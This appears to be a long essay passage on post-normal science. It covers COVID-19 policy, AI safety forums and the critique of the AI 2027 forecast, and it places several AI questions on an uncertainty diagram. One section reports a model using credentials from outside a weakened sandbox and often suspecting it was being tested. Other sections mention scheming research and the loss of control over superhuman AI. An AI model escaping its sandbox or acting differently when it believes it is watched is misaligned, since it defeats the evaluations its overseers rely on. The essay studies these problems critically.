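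Popular enthusiasm was a poor guide to which treatments worked. Ravetz described the malaria pills that President Trump promoted as "folk medicine against elite scientific medicine", though he would not vouch for them. By June 2020, a British trial had shown that the drug, hydroxychloroquine, did not help hospital patients. Of those who received it, 27 per cent died within four weeks, compared with 25 per cent of those who did not. The same trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives.

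### The price of a week

The main argument against wider deliberation is that infections grow while people talk. In mid-March 2020 the British government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) thought that cases were doubling every five or six days, but hospital data soon suggested every three or four. At a doubling time of three and a half days, infections quadruple in a week, and an epidemic would be 64 times as large by the end of a three-week citizens' panel as it was at the start.

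The UK Covid-19 Inquiry called the official response "too little, too late". It concluded that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 2020. That figure matches a 2021 Imperial model with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 10,000 to 33,000. The Inquiry's announcement did not include this range.

But there was hardly any wider deliberation to cause the delay. The BBC reports that Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, admitted that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could control the epidemic with precision. Pym's *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* reports that Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, did not want Britain to be the first country to give up on containment, although it had already failed. Outsiders were sometimes quicker. On 10 March, Tomás Pueyo, an engineer and entrepreneur,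 published an essay in which he told governments to act at once, and tens of millions of people read it. The *Nature* manifesto praises him for explaining models in plain language.

Clear messages matter too. Ravetz approved of "Stay Home, Protect the NHS, Save Lives" because it told people what to do and why. In May 2020 the government changed the slogan to "Stay Alert", which the leaders of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland refused to adopt. In its response to the Inquiry, the UK Government (2026) accepted that the state had failed to provide "clear, unequivocal public health messaging". But an unequivocal message can also be wrong, as the WHO's tweet about airborne spread was. A government can give one plain instruction and still publish the evidence for it and the doubts about it. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) defends SAGE's practice of giving ministers a single agreed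 summary, but calls publication the best protection against groupthink.

The "follow the science" slogan did more harm. The Inquiry found that it gave the false impression that ministers acted on SAGE's advice alone, which may have contributed to threats against scientists (reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry*, 2025). Advice on economic and social effects was much harder for the public to see. The Inquiry recommends, also in East Devon Watch, recruiting SAGE's experts openly and publishing other technical advice as well. Open recruitment would widen the range of specialists without slowing decisions, provided the government does it before an emergency.

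Decisions were also more urgent at some times than others. Nobody could have held a public debate about school closures in the third week of March, but cases in Britain were low from June to August. Parents, teachers and care workers could have spent those months discussing which restrictions to bring back first and whom each would hurt. The Inquiry found very little planning of any kind for a second wave.

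## 2006 to 2026: online forums as the peer community of AI safety

In January 2020, users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum were already debating how bad the new coronavirus might get. Both forums exist mainly for other subjects, including the danger that advanced AI will escape human control. Arguments about that danger developed on such forums partly because universities paid them little attention. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed the people who worried about it as "very fringe".

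### From a group blog to a field

In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, began writing on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of reasoning. Two years later they debated there at length whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected many systems to improve together and more slowly. They had no editor or referee, and neither persuaded the other.

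LessWrong grew out of that blog in 2009. The Effective Altruism Forum opened in 2014 for people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. A third site, the Alignment Forum, is for technical research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values. EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* dates the site's official launch to 29 October 2018. The site's founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have set up a conference or a journal, but that a forum now promised faster and more comprehensive peer review.

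In 2022 Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected the field's forum posts and papers and sorted them by their wording. They found several subfields growing in parallel, each with its own prominent researchers and ways of communicating. They also thought the emphasis on speed had made the field hard for newcomers to navigate. Their description of the field is now out of date because far more of the work has moved into AI companies and machine-learning conferences.

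### How the forums check a post

Moderators at LessWrong review each newcomer's first post. They had to rethink this step in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT brought in many newcomers who, according to *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, seemed more interested in discussing AI than in the site's standards of argument. In *LW moderation* (2023), a moderator ranked contributions on a scale with spam at 0 and anything written by a human at 1. The moderators had been approving everything at level 2 or above, where level 2 meant largely well written or at least earnest, and were now considering a minimum of 3, 4 or 5. The moderator had realised that the right minimum depends on how many new people arrive.

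The quality of approved posts also depends on the quality of submissions. Suppose moderators correctly judge 90 per cent of both good and bad posts. If half of all submissions are good, 90 per cent of the approved ones will be good. If only a tenth are good, the same moderators will approve as many bad posts as good ones.

LessWrong moderators send rejected users a reason from a set of templates. The template for "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content", reproduced in *Rejected Content Section*, states that moderators look for good reasoning and a new and interesting point. The site also lists rejected posts publicly. Few journals do anything similar, so outsiders can check this part of the process more easily than ordinary peer review.

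Readers then vote on the post. On LessWrong a new user's ordinary vote counts for one point and an established user's for two. Users can also cast a "strong" vote, which counts for more the higher their score is and may be worth about ten points for a veteran. The weighting protects the site from crowds of new accounts, but it gives the most say to people whom earlier voters liked. In 2022 LessWrong added a separate agreement vote for comments, so that a reader can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject.

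Anyone with an account can comment, and objections to a popular post may arrive within hours. The author can reply to them or ignore them. LessWrong also lets established authors delete comments on their own posts and ban particular users from commenting there, whereas journals don't give authors this power over referees.

Every year, LessWrong users review posts that are at least a year old. According to the site, a post needs two preliminary votes to enter the discussion and at least one written review to reach the final ballot. Each voter has a limited number of points, and each extra vote for the same post uses more points than the last. One vote uses one point and four use ten, which discourages people from using all their points on a favourite. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) reports that users nominated 339 posts from 2022. The two with the most votes were Yudkowsky's *AGI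 Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone, and his equally bleak announcement of a "Death With Dignity" strategy. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's partial rebuttal of Yudkowsky came fourth, so voters evidently don't reward only one side.

The EA Forum ran a similar review of its older posts. In *Decade Review update*, one organiser reports becoming more sceptical of some posts because of the written reviews, and says that without reviews old posts would be "just riding on their original karma", meaning their original score. This is an advantage over journals, which seldom ask anyone to reconsider a paper unless someone alleges fraud. But voters rated how valuable a post was, and a memorable idea can be valuable to readers without being true.

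Some authors also pay for criticism. In 2021 the funder Open Philanthropy invited specialists to review a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI threatens humanity, and published their reviews. The reviewers' estimates of the danger ranged from a tiny fraction of one per cent to more than 77 per cent. Invited review can expose a disagreement that large but can't resolve it. Other authors offer bounties to anyone who finds a mistake.

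### Who takes part

In the 2022 Effective Altruism Survey, which covers the wider movement as well as the forum's users, 29 per cent of respondents were women and 76 per cent were white. Respondents choose to take part, so the figures are rough. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes AI safety as a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues often live with or date one another. Much of the field's money comes from a few donors. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has spent more than $205 million on AI safety since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder.

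Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how this community produces and spreads its ideas through career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforce one another. For example, someone might read a forum, take the career advice given there, win a prize from a sympathetic funder and then write papers for the same readers. In a summary of the work for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Ahmed says that the community's culture "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims".

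The description would also fit many environmental scientists, who often have moral convictions. The more serious worry is that evidence may be less reliable when the same people produce and review it. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with the attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers wanted the animals to succeed and read too much into their behavior. In a passage that Transformer quotes, Summerfield's group points out that a small set of overlapping authors, who already expected very powerful AI soon, wrote most of the papers on scheming. The group takes the risk seriously and, as a good referee would, asks for better experiments, such as ones with proper control conditions.

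### Early warnings, copper tape and FTX

Forum users often cite COVID-19 as evidence that their way of reasoning works. On 27 January 2020 Matthew Barnett warned on the EA Forum that the virus might cause a severe global pandemic, three days before the WHO declared an international emergency and eight weeks before Britain locked down. The best-known warning, Jacob Falkovich's essay *Seeing the Smoke*, came in the last days of February and urged LessWrong readers to prepare and to stop worrying about looking foolish. By then Italy had sealed off several towns, share prices had fallen sharply, and a senior CDC official had told Americans to expect serious disruption. Forum users recognised the danger before most politicians and newspapers did, but not before the specialists whose reports they were reading.

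One correct alarm is also weak evidence of good judgment if the same people would have raised the alarm over most new outbreaks. Nobody seems to have counted the forums' false alarms.

Their practical advice was less impressive. A LessWrong thread that collected precautions in the same weeks prominently featured covering door handles and other surfaces with copper tape, because the virus dies faster on copper than on plastic. This was true but hardly mattered, since touching a contaminated surface generally carries less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of infection, according to a 2021 CDC estimate. Like the WHO, the commenters had mistakenly worried more about hands than about air.

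The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 was a worse failure. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest donors, and his foundation had announced grants and prizes for AI safety on the EA Forum. *Time* later reported that former colleagues had warned several of the movement's leaders about him years earlier. Little of this had reached the forum, and commenters can't test information that others keep private. Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted reviewers to judge people as well as products, which is especially hard when many reviewers receive money from the person they are judging.

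### The critique of AI 2027

The forums' most instructive review was of a forecast by some of their own members. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI takes over AI research and, in one of its two endings, kills nearly everyone. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the host describes how readers who clicked through to the appendices found numerical forecasts behind the story. In one of these, Eli Lifland and others estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do a leading company's programming better and faster than its best engineers.

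One of their methods used the "time horizon", the length of the tasks an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The testing organisation METR had found that this horizon was doubling about every seven months. Lifland's group estimated when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder. They gave a roughly 40 per cent probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

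On 19 June titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, examined the method and the code behind it. Titotal, a physicist who writes under a pseudonym, showed that this curve has a strange property. If the first doubling takes a time $T$, then all the doublings that will ever happen take

$$T + 0.9\,T + 0.9^2\,T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-0.9} = 10\,T .$$

With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, however short it is today. A simplified calculation shows how little the starting point matters. Take as the target a horizon of one working month, or about 10,000 minutes:

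| Horizon today | Time to target, doubling every 5 months | Time to target, each doubling 10 per cent faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 47 months | 31 months |
| 15 seconds | 76 months | 40 months |
| 15 thousandths of a second | 126 months | 47 months |

An AI with a horizon 60,000 times shorter reaches the target more than six years later on the steady curve, but little more than a year later on the accelerating curve. A forecast that is supposed to extrapolate from current ability should depend on it much more than the accelerating curve does.

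Lifland's group expected some acceleration because a person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so the last doublings may well be easier than the first, and because an AI that could do any task at all would have no finite horizon. This is a fair argument that the curve will eventually bend upwards, but it doesn't establish that the bend has already begun or that 10 per cent is the right figure, and titotal found that the curve fitted the past measurements badly.

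The critique also found plainer mistakes. In their second method, the forecasters fitted a curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, but the simulation never used the fit. A graph they had shown publicly also differed from the curve in their code. Another forum user, who replied with *The practical value of flawed models*, had already tried the code and set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, but had missed how odd the curve was.

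Lifland had checked titotal's draft for factual errors before it appeared. He and Kokotajlo then conceded several mistakes, promised to correct the write-up and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and called their model the "least bad" available. Titotal wanted a model to have strong conceptual justification or validation against existing data before anyone based decisions on it. Mac Lane and Keyfitz had disagreed similarly about computer models of global problems. People who have to plan with a poor forecast should at least know that it depends mainly on one untested assumption.

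The forecasters also admitted that they should probably have made their uncertainty clearer, or set the story later once Kokotajlo's median estimate had moved to 2028. In a longer reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, they rejected most of the criticisms and denied that the few mistakes made the model "bad". In December 2025 they replaced it with a new model that put the full automation of coding some years later. They said this was mainly because they now expected less help from AI along the way. By November 2026 they had sharply shortened their timelines again. The first model's curve would be a poor reason to believe the new dates even if they prove right.

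Much of the discussion was about manners. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked titotal for the substance of the critique but objected to the word "bad" in its title. The LessWrong version of Mowshowitz's piece records a protest from a commenter who had helped shape *AI 2027*, saying that *AI 2027* had never done anything so crude. The team that runs LessWrong had also built the *AI 2027* website, so part of the argument took place on a site run by people who had worked on the forecast under review. To their credit, they let the argument run, though a journal would have asked them to declare the interest.

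The economist Tyler Cowen took the affair as a reason for such forecasters to submit their work to journals. An independent editor could have made them answer the objections before publication. Instead, the critique appeared 11 weeks after *AI 2027*. By then the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, had said he had read the forecast, and far fewer people will have read the correction. But referees seldom run an author's code, so they could easily have missed the unused curve. Eleven weeks is also much less than the three years an official review took to correct Rasmussen's reactor study.

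### An extended peer community or a new guild

Titotal did not need a job in AI or a real name to correct a famous forecast, and the forecasters paid for the correction. In that respect the forums are the kind of extended peer community Funtowicz and Ravetz had in mind. They are also better organised than the climate blogs, because they have moderators and a way to reward good arguments from opponents, and their members often revisit old posts.

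But Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted to include everyone with a stake, while the forums admit people for how well they argue in a particular style. The forums have also developed their own credentials. Votes from users with high scores count for more. Membership of the Alignment Forum requires "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for newcomers to the field, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

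Collins and Evans would not object to any of this if the credentials matched relevant experience. They match it fairly well for the mathematics of a forecast, but less well for its assumptions about companies and armies, where skill at abstract argument is a poor substitute for having worked in one. The forums' knowledge has gaps even within computer science. Language-processing researchers complain in Transformer's article that newcomers from AI safety reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided such venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

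The forums are therefore closer to a new group of specialists than to an extended peer community, though the group is unusually easy to join and its members argue in public. A determined outsider can get a hearing there by first learning the members' language, as the AIDS activists did in medicine.

### Building a journal

Some members want a more formal guild. Conference review already exists for alignment work, but it is slow by the field's standards. AAAI, a large AI conference, closed full-paper submissions for its 2026 alignment track on 1 August 2025 and announced final decisions on 8 November, about three months later. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that three months in frontier AI is like three years elsewhere.

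The organisers of ILIAD, an alignment conference held in Berkeley in 2024, tried to improve peer review but at first did worse. *Proceedings of ILIAD* reports that nine papers took more than eight months. The organisers had assigned each author two other papers at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. For the next conference, they paid reviewers $200 for a useful report and $400 for an excellent one.

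Two people from that circle, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, then announced a permanent journal in *An Alignment Journal*. One reader remarked that phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" made it sound as though they were addressing only LessWrong, and was told that "it's just how we tend to talk". They have since recruited editors from MIT, Stanford and University College London as well as from the forums. The journal opened for submissions in October 2026, according to MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) in *The Alignment Journal*.

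It takes features from both systems. A second post in the *An Alignment Journal* series proposes to pay reviewers $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent report. Reviewers would also get $100 for each week they finish ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early and with the summary, would earn $1,500. The summary is the best of these ideas, because ordinary peer review publishes only the decision to accept, and nearly everything the referees found out is lost.

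Researchers can also nominate themselves to review a paper, as on a forum, but editors choose among them by expertise. Editors may have difficulty finding enough reviewers. At one point in the Alignment Journal's first months, its front page listed four papers under review, and the editors had filled three of the nine reviewers' places.

The journal will not review most claims about AI risk. According to its statement of scope, *The Alignment Journal*, the editors want results that would still matter if any particular model or data set disappeared. They will decline tests of what a model can do unless the tests come with a theoretical advance, and are unlikely to take papers on governance or effects on society. This scope makes sense for a small journal meant to last, but it would exclude most company risk assessments and probably the *AI 2027* timeline model.

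The Unjournal, a project that pays specialists to evaluate research publicly without accepting or rejecting it, may fill some of the gap. In notes for its *Team Discussion* (2026), staff considered a faster, lighter kind of evaluation for work on AI governance. One candidate was an October 2025 essay in which the philosopher Toby Ord drew conclusions about AI training from charts with figures missing. When the team met in April 2026, they asked whether the essay was still worth evaluating.

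## 2018 to 2026: AI questions on the diagram, and the dispute over sufficient evidence

Several writers have put AI as a whole in the outer, post-normal zone of Funtowicz and Ravetz's diagram of uncertainty and stakes.

In 2018, the policy researcher Maciej Kuziemski argued in Project Syndicate's *A Precautionary Approach to Artificial Intelligence* that AI was a perfect example of a post-normal puzzle, for which policy could not wait until science caught up. Part of his evidence was an *MIT Technology Review* comparison of 19 major studies, whose forecasts ranged from 1.8 million to two billion jobs destroyed worldwide. The comparison exaggerated the disagreement somewhat, because the lowest figure was for 2020 and the highest for 2030. Even so, a thousandfold range is too wide to guide employment policy.

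### The European AI Act as a list of known risks

In 2025, Claudia Amodio, a law professor at the University of Ferrara, made a more detailed argument in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*. The paper mainly criticizes the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It bans systems in the first group. The maker of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must manage its risks, show that it meets the rules before selling it, and monitor it afterwards. The law presumes that a maker who follows the official technical standards has complied.

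Amodio sees a contradiction in the Act, which requires monitoring because AI systems change and behave unpredictably, but whose main tools only work if somebody can list the risks in advance. The duty to manage risks covers systems that the Act designates as high-risk, but not others that become dangerous through misuse. Monitoring concentrates on "known and reasonably foreseeable risks", so makers have little reason to look for others. Amodio wants extended peer communities to help write the standards, and prefers two assessment methods from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. Officials, companies, academics and civil groups use these methods to examine a country's readiness for AI or the ethical effects of a particular system, including whether anyone should use it at all.

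The criticism of the Act is convincing, but the comparison is too favorable to UNESCO. UNESCO's methods are advisory, so they can leave their categories open, whereas companies need to know beforehand whether a law that imposes fines applies to them. Amodio's examples of what UNESCO's ethical assessment would catch, such as a biased hiring algorithm, are also hypothetical.

Amodio also likens AI to the zero-infinity risks of nuclear power. The comparison fits only loosely, because reactor engineers agreed that a catastrophic meltdown was improbable, while AI researchers disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is improbable.

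### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society a great deal but took decades to do it and stayed under human control. This use of "normal" is unrelated to Kuhn's.

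"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will spread slowly because new methods have to be turned into products, and people then have to reorganise their work around them. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the jobs. By August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been predicting what doctors already knew.

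Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right, and to prepare for catastrophes by building resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover. They think drastic measures against superintelligent AI would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Unlike some of their critics, they admit they could be wrong. They disagree with Amodio mainly about whether research can remove the uncertainty, much of which she describes as irreducible.

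Probably neither side is right about AI as a whole, because "AI" covers questions of very different kinds. Here are five that were open or recently settled in late 2026. The placements are a matter of judgment:

| Question | Uncertainty | Purposes | Zone | Useful reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do driverless cars injure fewer people? | Technical | Mostly shared | Applied science | Traffic statisticians, insurers |
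| Do new results break lattice encryption? | Methodological | Mostly shared | Professional consultancy | Cryptographers |
| Has AI caused a shortage of office jobs? | Methodological | Conflicting | Consultancy for the cause, post-normal for the remedy | Economists, employers, workers |
| Do safety tests work on a model that suspects a test? | Methodological, becoming epistemological | Partly conflicting | Edge of post-normal | Testers with access, people who see the model in use |
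| Would superhuman AI escape human control? | Epistemological | Conflicting | Post-normal | No single profession |

### Injuries and driverless cars

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes its crash figures. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The company puts the rate for human drivers on comparable streets at 3.77. By that comparison, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841.

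The comparison is harder than it looks. Driverless-car companies have to report every crash in which anyone claims to be hurt, but according to a federal estimate, 32 per cent of injury crashes between human drivers never reach the police. Waymo raised the human rate to allow for this. Without the correction, the human rate would be about

$$3.77 \times 0.68 \approx 2.6$$

crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have had 74 per cent fewer. The most disputable step in the calculation therefore makes little difference to the conclusion.

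Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but outsiders have checked it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers read the reports of 736 crashes of automated cars and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22 per cent of them. Counting only crashes of that kind, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million miles. Insurers make good reviewers because they lose money if they misjudge the risk in either direction.

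The company's comparison leaves out freeways, and 271 million miles is too few to show much about deaths, since American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS announcement, describes sorting crash reports by hand as unsustainable as fleets grow. More miles and better records would resolve most of this uncertainty. People can still disagree about driverless taxis, for instance because human drivers may lose their jobs, but that does not make the injury rate less certain.

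### An attack on lattice encryption

A lattice is a regular grid of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. Some newer kinds of encryption rely on the difficulty of finding the grid point closest to a given position, which should be hard even for a future quantum computer. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave several cryptographers results that one of its internal models had found. The most prominent was a quantum algorithm for attacking certain "structured" lattices, which have a repeating pattern that makes them efficient. US encryption standards use lattices of this family.

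Anthropic published the results two weeks later. *The Record*, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the proofs were in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The same day a panel of specialists, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Leaving out minor factors, the panel gives the attack's running time as

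$$n^{\,\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n},$$

where $n$ is the size of each structured block, $k$ is the number of blocks, and $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ is some polynomial in $k$. If $k$ stays fixed, this grows much more slowly with $n$ than cryptographers had believed possible. But the US standards fix $n$ at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising $k$, where the new method gives no such advantage. Even at the lowest level, the attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ operations. That is a number of about 300 digits, while the number of atoms in the visible universe has about 80.

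The stakes were enormous, since bank payments and private messages depend on encryption. But there was little conflict of purposes, because almost everybody wants encryption to remain secure. The computer check settled whether the proofs were correct. Whether someone would improve the attack was still a matter of professional judgment, to which a public meeting would have added little. CIRG expected improvements, and advised users to continue the move to the new standards, choose the highest security level they could support, and consider combining schemes based on different mathematics.

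The panel could work so fast because it had the results. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet. They had told the US government and said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they withheld their methods. This is sensible while attackers could use the details, but it prevents outside cryptographers from checking the reassurance. Funtowicz and Ravetz observed that secrecy can push a question outward on the diagram even when the underlying science is certain.

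The announcement is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development, because researchers found these weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies' response fits the essay better. Both are moving their own systems to newer encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned, which is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

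### The missing office jobs

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to research reported by Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs* for the news site Axios. The economist Gad Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, estimated that employment in finance, insurance, information and business services was about 3 million, or 8 per cent, below trend. He attributed most of the gap to causes other than mass layoffs.

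Nobody can count a missing job, so the size of the gap depends on the trend line. Levanon extended the growth of 2015 to 2019, which was 1.9 per cent a year, to 2026. His figures imply about 33 million such jobs in 2019. If growth would have slowed to 1.5 per cent anyway, the gap shrinks by

$$33\ \text{million} \times (1.019^7 - 1.015^7) \approx 1\ \text{million}.$$

He allowed for this, and thought that even a generous reduction would leave 2 million jobs missing.

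The cause is harder to establish. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) lists corrections to overhiring during the pandemic, efforts to streamline companies, and automation, including by AI. Any of these could produce the same gap below the trend, so comparing groups is more informative. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. Comparing subjects removes the effect of anything that hit all graduates equally, but it cannot fully remove the effect of a slump in, say, software companies that had other causes. *What is really happening to jobs*, from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, concludes that AI's effect on total employment is probably small, but that it may explain part of the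 trouble new graduates have.

Economists can narrow the question further with ordinary methods. Managers could help, since they know why they left a post empty, although some may blame AI rather than admit that they hired too many people in 2021. The range of estimates is already far smaller than the one Kuziemski cited, but he was writing about forecasts, and an existing gap is much easier to measure. Payroll data cannot settle whether employers, taxpayers or graduates should bear the cost of the gap, because that is a dispute over purposes.

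### Testing a model that suspects a test

Researchers often test whether an AI model behaves safely by staging situations in which it could misbehave and counting how often it does. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of dangerous behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. Help Net Security reported that the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine it, in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for its predecessor, Mythos 5.

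However, Mythos 5.2 also stated more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 per cent of cases in a British government test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

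Those figures come from different tests, but putting them together illustrates the problem. Let $a$ be the rate of misbehaviour when the model suspects a test and $b$ the rate when it does not. Then

$$0.96\,a + 0.04\,b = 0.031 .$$

If suspicion makes no difference, the model misbehaves in 3.1 per cent of trials whether or not it suspects a test. If it never misbehaves when suspicious, then $b$, the rate when it is not suspicious, is 78 per cent. Nobody has evidence of a rate close to that, but the average alone cannot rule it out. Testers could examine the unsuspicious cases separately, but they would need 2,500 trials to collect about a hundred, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

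Some evidence is reassuring. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, voiced suspicion less often and still scored 3.3 per cent in the sandbox, so the low rate probably does not depend entirely on suspicion.

The car industry had a similar problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which contained software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose this by measuring emissions with portable instruments on ordinary drives. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, whereas an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. But both problems call for measuring behaviour in normal use as well as in the laboratory.

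This question has moved outward on the diagram as models have improved. A more realistic test helps until the next model detects that it is also a test. The doubt then extends from a particular score to whether staged tests can measure what they are meant to measure at all.

### Losing control of superhuman AI

The question of whether people could control AI much more capable than themselves is the most clearly post-normal of the five. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed the academic literature on it in *AI going rogue?* (2026). They searched two large databases of peer-reviewed work in September 2024, found 233 entries, and kept 81 after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers. They concluded that futures involving such AI can be neither proved nor disproved, and that reviewers can only judge how plausible they are.

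Many of the 81 papers were weak. Some assumed that the danger begins when machines become conscious, and one supposed that an AI would acquire motives once it became aware of its mortality. Bareis and colleagues had expected the databases' standards to ensure careful argument, so their findings are a fair criticism of peer review in this field. They are a poorer guide to the strongest arguments about losing control of AI, many of which appeared on forums or in conference and company papers that the search would have missed. The review also mistakenly names the investor Marc Andreessen among those who helped bring existential risk into American policy, although he has publicly ridiculed such fears.

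The whole argument is "neither proved nor disproved," but researchers can test some of its steps, such as whether today's models break out of a sandbox or whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They cannot yet test a superhuman system. Other professions can check other steps, as an electrical engineer could for the power grid. None can judge the whole argument, so the numbers people attach to it are unreliable.

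### How long policy should wait

If evidence on some of these questions will stay poor for years, governments have to decide how much of it they need before they act. Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, wants policy to rest on rigorous evidence and scientific consensus. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it, and forming a consensus about it. Researchers already produce a great deal of evidence, and the International AI Safety Report, by 96 experts, summarises it. Bommasani found no established body that forms a consensus, and proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, should do so.

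Bommasani's model is the IPCC, whose authors seek agreement through argument rather than voting. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI that partly follows the IPCC's example. NeurIPS has enough people, with more than 16,000 attending in 2024, but it depends heavily on money from the AI industry. Bommasani concedes this and thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage it. A more basic difficulty is that AI researchers are the right experts for only some of the questions. They would have little special authority on graduate employment, and the best reviewers of Waymo's figures work for an institute funded by insurers.

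Earlier in 2025, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had attacked the slogan of evidence-based policy in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that a very high standard of proof makes governments neglect risks that are new or hard to measure, and that tobacco and oil companies used the same demand to delay regulation. They add that companies control much of the evidence about AI, so a government that waits for proof may be waiting for something only the regulated companies can supply. They conclude that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, for example through duties to document systems and report incidents.

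Crash reporting for driverless cars supports them. American companies have to report crashes but not the miles their cars drive. The IIHS researchers found 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police involving cars from Cruise, a rival of Waymo, and ten involving cars from another rival, Zoox. They could not tell whether either company's crash rate was good or bad, because only Waymo had disclosed its mileage. A rule requiring companies to report mileage would not need prior proof that the cars were dangerous. Bommasani could accept such a rule without changing his position on evidence, so the two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest.

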